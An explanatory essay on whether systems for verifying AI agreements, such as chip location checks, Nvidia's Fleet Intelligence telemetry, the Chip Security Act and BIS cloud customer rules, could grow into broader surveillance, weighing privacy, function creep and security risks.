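# Could the Infrastructure for Verifying AI Agreements Become a Tool of Global Surveillance?

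## What verifying an AI agreement involves, and when it becomes surveillance

An AI agreement is a commitment by states or companies to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. The parties might promise to train no model above a certain size, or to test every large model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Verifying an agreement means gathering enough evidence to judge whether a party keeps it. Many proposals start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, because it comes from physical machines that an inspector can find and count. Critics worry that a system for watching some computers under an AI agreement could later watch many more, for other reasons.

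States would want verification because they distrust each other. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a state that restrains its own AI programme while a rival carries on may fall behind strategically, so it may refuse any restraint unless it can check that the rival is complying too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Such a state would lie in its own reports, so inspectors need evidence that it cannot easily fake. Getting that evidence often means looking more closely, which reduces privacy.

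In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter does not specify those tools, but experts link it to a wish for neutral, government-backed checks to confirm that every company is slowing down at the same time, since none can credibly slow down alone.

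### Why compute is the favoured point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are more like ordinary property, because while one user is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it.

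An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for AI, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers of the largest models run tens of thousands of them together, which makes the work hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster (a group of chips working as one system) of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. By January 2026, the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most data centres show up on satellite images, though some may sit underground or inside other industrial sites.

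Few firms make or own the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers just five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

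Everyday computers far outnumber AI chips, though the available figures count different things. Epoch AI puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity in which one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3. Ericsson (2026) reports 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2025, or some 370 for each H100-equivalent. Manufacturers shipped 284.7 million personal computers in 2025, according to the preliminary count in *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), and 15.6 million servers, including AI servers (DIGITIMES, 2026). A typical Nvidia AI server holds eight chips, so 20 million H100s would fill only about 2.5 million servers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up 0.00026 percent of all chips produced in 2022, or about one in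 385,000. That share has very likely grown since, but a rule limited to AI chips would still exempt almost every computer in the world.

A system that tracked every AI chip would reach well beyond the famous AI laboratories. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so most of the tracked chips would be used by others.

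### What an inspector would need to know

An agreement might require up to four kinds of evidence, depending on its terms. Inspectors may need chip tracking to learn where the chips are, and rules for cloud providers to learn who uses them, since most users rent chips from cloud companies. A limit on training requires a measure of each training run, usually the total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it uses. If the agreement requires safety tests, someone has to establish what a model was tested for and how it did. Sastry and colleagues mention one way to enforce this requirement, in which a developer must hand over audit results before a cloud company grants it a large amount of compute.

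These checks differ a good deal in how much they reveal about other people's work. An official can confirm a chip's location without learning anything about the program on it. Measuring a training run requires records from inside the data centre, and most data centres mix AI work with their customers' other computing. Sastry and colleagues warn that even a visit to count chips could expose other secrets, and they judged in 2024 that states would probably not accept foreign monitoring of their computations with the techniques available then.

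Engineers developed "information barriers" for a version of this problem in nuclear inspections. These devices give an inspector just enough information about a warhead to confirm that a state is complying. The counterpart for AI would be a chip or program that reports only yes or no on whether a computation broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues thought such technology could, "if feasible and secure", sharply reduce the potential for surveillance.

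### How one record can serve both purposes

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people or organisations to gain information that can be used to control them. Verification overlaps with surveillance because an inspector who learns that a company has broken a limit can use that knowledge against the company, as the agreement is meant to allow. Problems arise when the inspector also learns other things, or when others gain access to what the inspector has learned.

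Take an invented example. An agreement forbids any unreported training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in a US executive order of 2023 that the government has since revoked. A cloud company's billing system holds this line: a firm, named, rented 4,000 H100s for 21 days in March. Sastry and colleagues give the peak speed of an H100 as 990 trillion operations per second. Three weeks are about 1.8 million seconds, so the most the firm can have computed is

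4,000 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (1.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

That is about a fourteenth of the limit. At the 30 percent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume for real training, the figure drops to around 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The inspector can approve this rental without knowing what the firm used it for.

If the firm is a newspaper sorting through leaked government files, an interior ministry can learn from the same line that the newspaper has started a large project, when it began and roughly what it spent. A competitor with access to the line could guess at a coming product.

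The inspector also has a reason to collect more such lines. The firm might have split one large run among fifteen cloud companies, each of which saw only a harmless rental. To rule that out, somebody has to combine all the providers' records and match them by customer. The resulting central database of who computes how much is useful both to an honest verifier and to a government that wants to monitor its critics.

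Function creep occurs when a system is extended to purposes, people or data beyond those that justified its introduction. This could happen to the billing records in all three ways. A tax office could ask for them, a lower threshold could bring in smaller customers, and a new regulation could require providers to log which programs their customers run. Each step could be taken in good faith and look modest compared with the one before it.

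### The risks that advocates themselves list

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom held posts at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, favour compute governance, so their account of its dangers is worth taking seriously. They warn that governments could also use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule.

They list personal privacy first. Nearly every part of modern life involves computers, so almost any monitoring of computation could expose something private. They note that most of the measures they discuss target corporate developers, but reports on cloud customers could still reveal sensitive facts about individuals as well as companies. Commercial and strategic secrets could leak too. AI companies restrict some details of their training runs to a handful of employees, and cloud providers say little about where their data centres are or how they operate.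 Each official who receives such information creates another way for it to reach competitors or hostile states.

Their third concern is the concentration of power. They judged that control over computation was fairly widely distributed in 2024, even though chip production was not. A regulator with authority over large concentrations of compute would hold an increasingly important economic and political resource, and companies might try to capture that regulator for their own ends. The tools also carry technical dangers, since an intruder could take over a remote "kill switch" and a store of usage records would attract thieves. Sastry and colleagues based these concerns on general principles and the history of centralised power. They had little direct experience to draw on because, as they acknowledged, compute governance was in its infancy.

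Their main safeguard is scope. They would leave out consumer hardware, small-scale AI computing and chips that have nothing to do with AI. In 2024 the line was easy to draw, because a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was beyond any individual, university laboratory or start-up. They put its price at no less than $100 million. (Their footnote actually prices a run the size of GPT-4's, a fifth as large, so on their own assumptions the bill would be nearer $500 million.)

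Whether that line holds depends on what the rule is for. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability, while the most advanced models need more. A rule that covers only the most advanced models can therefore apply to just a few giant data centres, and its threshold can even rise. But a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach has to extend to smaller and cheaper machines as they become able to produce it. The 2023 executive order already set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help in designing biological weapons. That threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the general one.

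Sastry and colleagues also concede that consumer hardware may become harder to separate from AI hardware. Linking many gaming processors into one training system was not practical when they wrote, but they saw no fundamental obstacle to it. If that changes, they advise leaving the small machines ungoverned, relying more on other policies and using the large, governable machines to build defences. A government that believed the danger to be catastrophic might well prefer to extend monitoring to those small machines. Technology alone would not prevent this, so they also call for statutory limits on what regulators may request and from whom, with court review, public reporting and a review of the thresholds at least once a year.

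### Five questions for any monitoring system

How easily a verification system could grow into general surveillance depends on details that are rarely clear from its name. Five questions help identify them.

Verification schemes differ in how much they monitor. A registry of data-centre AI chips covers a small fraction of the world's computers. A rule for every cluster above some low threshold might include a university department's cluster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about universal surveillance is the extreme case, because it extends monitoring to people.

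A verification method can reveal only a yes or no, or it can reveal a location, a customer's name and hours of use, or the contents of the computation. If nobody collects the data, it can't leak and a later government can't demand it.

*Who holds the data and the keys?* Billing records scattered among cloud companies pose a smaller threat than the same records held by one ministry. Keys are cryptographic secrets used to read protected data or authorise a chip to run. If several rival parties must each supply a key, none can misuse the system alone.

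A verification system can sometimes be extended just by changing the rules, because the equipment already collects more than the current rules require. In other cases, the manufacturer would have to send out a software update, which can reach many machines quickly. Adding new hardware is the slowest and most expensive option, because someone has to design it, build it and wait for owners to replace what they have.

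*Would the people being watched know?* A customer who must send in a passport before renting chips knows about the check, but one whose provider quietly forwards usage records may never find out. Court review and public protest, two of the usual remedies for abuse, depend on somebody knowing about the abuse.

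## Location checks on exported AI chips

Governments and companies have gone further in checking the location of chips than any other fact an AI agreement might require, though they do it to enforce export controls. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying its most advanced AI chips without a licence. American authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth have still reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries, with Southeast Asia as an important transit point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In 2026 US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China.

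Export officials want to know whether a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. Inspectors under an AI agreement would want to know the same thing, so a tool built for either group could also be used by the other.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. The chip needs its own secret key to sign messages. The server, often called a landmark, needs a known position and an accurate clock. A check takes four steps.

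1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The server records the time of arrival and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh number shows that it replied just now.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

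Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The signal has to travel out and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds allows a distance of at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km.

If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

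All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is much better evidence of its location than a slow one. Suppose a server in Singapore tests a chip. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so a reply over fibre within 10 milliseconds rules out both. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a Chinese city or from a data centre across town with a congested connection, so the chip's owner would have to repeat the test or offer some other proof.

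Using more servers narrows the region. Suppose a second server stands 1,500 km from the first and also gets its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,000 km of both. On a flat map, the two circles overlap in a lens 500 km wide and about 1,300 km long. The lens covers about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden, compared with about 3.1 million for each circle. That is often precise enough to tell one country from another, but far too coarse to identify a building.

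The messages contain only a random number and a signature, so they reveal nothing about the programs on the chip or the data it is processing. They do show that the chip is switched on and connected. Whoever runs the server also sees the network address the reply came from, and could keep the results and build a history of when each chip went offline and whether it reappeared in another part of the world.

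### What Nvidia's monitoring software collects

The main working example is a monitoring service that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced in December 2025 for companies that run its chips in data centres. The service, later called Fleet Intelligence, was "opt-in", and customers would install it themselves. Nvidia listed only operational benefits: staying within a power budget, finding hot spots before they age the equipment, and spotting failing parts early.

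The announcement did not mention smuggling, but journalists raised it at once. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, following a Reuters report, described a feature that could show which country a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) was operating in. Tom's Hardware says the method combines the chip's telemetry, the operating data it reports about itself, with measurements of network delay, so it relies on the same physics as the ping.

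Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program (an agent) on each server. The agent reads data from the chips and the machine around them and streams it to a free cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can see the whole fleet on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. They can also save a sample of the output to their own disk.

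Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items the agent collects and gives a reason for each. The agent sends descriptions of the machine once, resends them when they change, and continually sends readings of the machine's activity.

| Kind of data | Examples | Reasons that Nvidia gives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number of each GPU, permanent machine identifier, machine's name on the network | Warranty, inventory, troubleshooting |
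| Network | Private and public IP addresses, hardware address of each network interface | Tracing outside access, auditing, mapping the network |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, drivers and firmware | Compatibility, known faults, security |
| Equipment | Processor type, memory, disks and how full they are | Planning capacity |
| Power and heat | Watts drawn, total energy used, temperatures, slowdowns caused by heat | Cooling, billing, comparing tenants' consumption |
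| Activity | Share of time that each kind of circuit is busy, memory in use | Tuning performance, scheduling work |
| Traffic | Bytes moving between GPUs and between a GPU and its host | Finding bottlenecks |
| Faults | Memory errors, failed links, driver errors | Replacing parts before they fail |

The agent does not collect programs, files, users' questions to a model, or the model itself. However, specialists can sometimes infer the type of computation from the readings it does collect. Tensor cores are the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and the agent reports how busy they are and which number formats they are handling. Nvidia describes the running total of energy use partly as a way to see "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time".

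Location is not on the list. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes how customers sort machines into "compute zones", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. A new machine appears as unassigned until someone assigns it to one. A label the owner entered would not convince an auditor by itself. The public IP address is better evidence because it usually indicates the country, and the timing of messages is better still.

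The auditor would also need to know that the chip behind a serial number is genuine. Fleet Intelligence checks this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity and software. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on request, but only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

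Nvidia is therefore involved in every part of the system. The certificates on the chips trace back to Nvidia, its service checks the measurements, and its cloud stores the records for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also collects "anonymous signals" about faults from all its installations to improve its failure predictions.

Nvidia told Reuters, when asked about the new service, that no feature of its GPUs allows Nvidia or "a remote actor" to disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only and cannot change a machine's settings. Chips that refuse to run without permission are a separate proposal, and Fleet Intelligence does not need them. A later version of the agent could do more, though customers who read the published code would have a fair chance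 of noticing.

### How an optional tool became compulsory

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary for most of its first year. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. As Tom's Hardware explains, partner status brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could use it as leverage. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, and it had not made clear whether existing partners would have to join.

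On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the press release as saying that customers will use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. The stated purpose was now to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

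Nvidia said more than 100,000 GPUs were already covered. If each counted as one H100, they would make up about half a percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. Newer chips count for more, but the share is still small. The new requirement should raise it.

Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would determine a chip's location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not disclose any penalty for refusing. TechRadar describes Nvidia as doing the verifying, whereas the press release assigns this to the customer.

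Privacy depends heavily on which account is right. If each customer shows its own records to an auditor, the government has to ask each company separately, and each company knows what it handed over. If Nvidia can provide every customer's records, a single request could cover every neocloud outside the United States. This would need no new equipment, because the records are already in Nvidia's cloud.

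This resembles function creep in at least two respects. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence to keep data centres running, but within a year made it a tool for enforcing export controls. It also extended the system from volunteers to a whole class of foreign companies. It is less clear whether the data collected changed. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* says the neoclouds have to provide "additional information" about location, but Nvidia had not specified what that would include.

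In Nvidia's defence, it made both changes openly. It announced the requirement in a press release, named the agency that would benefit and had already published the code. Anyone who read the coverage in December 2025 could have foreseen the use against smugglers.

Nvidia made this extension openly, but it was still function creep, and the companies it affected had little say in it. No legislature had voted for the requirement. Nvidia imposed it the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China, so it had strong reasons to look strict. A neocloud that objects can complain or lobby, but the decision is Nvidia's. It can also look for another supplier, but there are few to choose from, and a company whose staff and software depend on Nvidia's chips cannot change quickly.

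### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told her that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the measure needed, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes. The final text had not appeared, and both chambers still had to pass the package. The Act's prospects were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

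A detailed version from earlier in the process is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to the House of Representatives. It dates from 28 June, and the enacted wording may differ. Under this version, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism has to allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Four kinds qualify:

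- periodic audits or stock counts at the site that the government approved;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a company based in the United States, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

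The amendment calls the second kind "attestations", which are a company's statements about its stock and involve no signature from a chip. To give them, the company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, from operation to disposal. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to". Huizenga's wording does not require a tag, however, since manual inspection could satisfy the rule.

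The choice among the four mechanisms affects how much anyone learns. A yearly stock count shows where the chips were on one day, whereas a server could check their location every hour by pinging them. The Secretary may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a trusted firm in Japan might send a letter while a new firm in Malaysia has its chips pinged.

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law.

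| Time after enactment | What the Secretary of Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on possible mechanisms and recommend a set |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Must issue the final rule and begin requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Must assess stronger mechanisms and report to Congress |
| Up to 2 years after completing an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

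If the Secretary completes the last assessment on its deadline, five years after enactment, a stronger mechanism could become mandatory as late as the seventh year.

Some critics find all this too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal experience, criticizes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman objects that its "periodic" audits need not be random, as good nuclear inspections are, and that its deadlines are far too slow for the pace of AI. That version also required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's version requires them only as far as they are consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations, which gives the Commerce Department more room to accept weak mechanisms. Criticism like Rehman's creates pressure for closer monitoring, because the obvious way to fix audits that a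 determined smuggler could predict is to conduct them more often and with less warning.

### Who would hold the records

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, argues on its campaign site for the Act that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. That is a fair account of how the checks might work day to day. A company would ping its chips and keep the results. The final rule might require it to notify BIS only when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not reached a prohibited user, or when there were signs of tampering.

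However, the enforcement section of Huizenga's text goes further. It allows the Secretary to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip abroad, and to "maintain a record" that includes each chip's location and current end-user. To fill the record, the Secretary may demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The text does not require the Secretary to use these powers, so the Commerce Department might never create the record. But if the enacted version keeps the wording, whether the campaign's reassurance holds will depend on how officials use them.

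Such a register would list chips and their users, but not the users' work. An entry for a company with 10,000 chips would reveal little beyond the company's size, but an entry for a small research group with its own server would reveal to a foreign government that the group has serious computing power and where the server is. The amendment does not specify how long the department may keep the entries or which other agencies may see them.

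The amendment applies two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One restricts the public release of information that officials gather under the export laws, which protects trade secrets but also hides the register from outsiders. The other exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. Sastry and colleagues had recommended court review and public reporting as safeguards for this kind of system. Congress would receive regular reports, partly classified if need be, but a foreign company would find it hard to challenge its entry in the register in an American court.

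A smaller worry is that requiring a failure notice for every unconfirmed chip will produce many false alarms from places with poor connections, unless the rule allows time for a second attempt. As the Singapore example showed, a slow reply proves very little. Huizenga's text does call for the Secretary to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before a failure is reported.

### What the Act leaves open

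The later assessments could lead to something broader than a location system. Each must examine ways to prevent tampering with chips, and "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". A chip's position alone cannot reveal unauthorised use, because somebody also has to know who is using the chip and perhaps what for. Cloud companies' identity checks aim to establish this. The first assessment already has to look for mechanisms that detect whether a chip has been illegally "accessed" as well as diverted. The assessments must also consider how to "identify and monitor smuggling intermediaries", so they cover people and companies as well as chips.

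Under the best-known safeguard in the text, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means that a device works only in permitted places.) The Secretary therefore has no duty to require kill switches, but the safeguard does not forbid them, and another clause preserves every power that the Secretary already has under other laws. Similarly, the Act would not compel the Secretary to require location features that need physical changes to the hardware. A later Secretary who wanted them would have to find the authority but would not face a clear prohibition.

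Other limits are firmer. The duty covers chips that companies send or move abroad, and the text does not direct the Secretary to apply it to chips inside the United States. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres, such as laptops, phones and gaming cards. The Secretary must keep revising the definition so that it still covers only data-centre products. When considering stronger mechanisms, the Secretary must also prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

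### Objections from industry and from Beijing

Industry groups have criticised the idea on technical grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington organisation that runs coalitions of technology and security companies, warns that tracking features could create new vulnerabilities. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, questions whether the checks are feasible. Both speak for companies that would bear the cost, so their arguments need testing but may still be sound.

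Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection is now much weaker. Days before the Act got through its last stage of negotiation, Nvidia announced that it would require its foreign customers to use software that can track its processors' location, which it later advertised as a "new piece of technology". The objection still has some force against ping-based checks at large scale and for chips from other designers, but it has little against the Act as a whole, because a stock count also meets the Act's requirements.

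The security objection is stronger. Any channel through which a chip reports to an outside server is another target to defend against attack. A database of serial numbers, network addresses and sites would also interest thieves and foreign intelligence services, whoever held it. Supporters can answer that a signed reply to a ping gives the server no control over the chip, and that Nvidia's agent is read-only and open to inspection. Those features do protect the chip, but they don't secure the database.

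Nvidia had made a version of the security argument itself, when it was under suspicion from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence with the summons.

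Nvidia denied the charge. A few days later it published a post saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any hidden control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in access for the authorities.

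Fleet Intelligence is visible software that reads data, so it does not contradict Reber's post, which was about hidden hardware that gives control. But its new role makes Beijing's complaint harder to dismiss. The Chinese regulator was worried about tracking as well as remote shutdown, and by the end of 2026 an American company was requiring foreign customers to run a program that reports to the company's cloud and supports audits by the American government. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur or Riyadh might reasonably dislike that, even if the chips contain no backdoor.

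For an AI agreement between rival powers, trust is probably a more serious obstacle than the physics. Signal timing works the same way for everyone, but each side has to trust the servers that measure it and the keys that identify the chips. For most of the world's AI chips, both would currently be American. China would have little reason to accept results from a system that the United States designed to keep chips out of China. A system acceptable to both sides would need landmark servers under joint or neutral control and a way for each side to check that it can trust the other's keys.

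### Which extensions would be easy

Extending these checks to all the world's computers would be slow. Nvidia's agent supports three generations of the company's own data-centre chips, and other designers would have to build or adopt something similar. The Act would also cover those designers, but only for their data-centre products abroad. Congress would have to vote again to include domestic data centres or home computers, which belong to voters.

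Learning more about the same chips would be much easier. Fleet Intelligence already collects data on power use, tensor-core activity and traffic between chips, and stores it for a year by default. An auditor who now asks only for identity and location could later ask for this data too, and Nvidia could make disclosing it a condition of supply, as it did with use of the tool. This would require no engineering changes. Under the Act, the Secretary could require stronger mechanisms by regulation after a yearly assessment.

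The owner of a data centre would know about such a change, having installed the agent and agreed to the terms, but the owner's customers might not. A laboratory in Jakarta that rents 200 GPUs for a month generates most of the activity that the agent records, but it may never learn that the readings went to Nvidia unless the cloud company says so.

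## Identity checks on cloud customers

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. A data centre in Malaysia can keep every chip it bought and rent them all, over the internet, to a company in Shanghai. To detect this, an AI agreement would need rules for checking the data centre's customers. Banks already have to establish who their clients are and who owns or controls them, and American officials have been trying to apply similar know-your-customer (KYC) rules to companies that rent out computing power.

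### The American proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud providers report to the Commerce Department when foreign customers train large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity" (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025). Each report would have included the customer's name, address, telephone numbers, email and IP addresses, and means and source of payment.

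BIS had in mind general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its examples of malicious activity included denial-of-service attacks, tricking people into giving up access to their accounts, and generating misinformation. Almost any large language model can write misinformation, so a strict reading would have exempted very few. BIS left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to judge a model's capabilities. A cloud provider can find a customer's name and payment details in its billing records, but it can't tell from those records what a half-trained model will be able to do.

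The proposal would have implemented two executive orders. One, from the last days of Donald Trump's first term, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, including those who trained no models. The other, Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, called for the reports on training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, removing the requirement behind the reports. Lu still described the proposal as a draft in autumn 2025, and the rule that BIS brought into force a year later works quite differently.

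### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers, partly because companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

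BIS responded with an interim final rule, a type of regulation that companies must follow while the public is still commenting on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November 2026, the rule was in force on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target,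 but the embargo list also includes Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and Nicaragua, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold after its chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. This is because BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", although the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centres run by American companies get no exception. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to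 obtain a licence if they want to continue.

### How much computing 12 million units is

"Significant" appears to mean more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power that American export rules use. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. The H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

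990 × 16 ≈ 15,840 TPP per chip, and

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 chips.

That many H100s would fill 95 servers and draw about a megawatt. Running continuously at 30 percent utilisation, they would take about 14 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the general reporting threshold in Biden's order. A data centre using newer, faster chips would need fewer of them to reach the limit. WilmerHale calls this limit notably low. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence.

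A threshold of a megawatt still excludes most of the world's computing. A data centre with 500 H100s and no links to others can't exceed it, whoever its customers are. But in larger data centres, the rule also affects customers who use far less power than that.

### Why the small customers get checked too

A restricted company that rents one server with eight H100s uses about 1 percent of the threshold. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the access that all restricted companies receive together, so whether the data centre's operator needs a licence depends on what the others rent. Ninety-five such customers would have 760 chips in total, which would put the data centre over the limit. Katten describes the limit as applying to a single company, and BIS's text uses "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. On Katten's reading, the eight chips matter only if the company belongs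 to a larger group, which the operator can't know without finding out who owns it.

On either reading, the operator has to investigate customers who turn out to have no connection with China, because a Brazilian software firm and a Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese group may look the same on an invoice. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. It expects this even when the combined rentals of the unidentified customers would not push the total over the limit.

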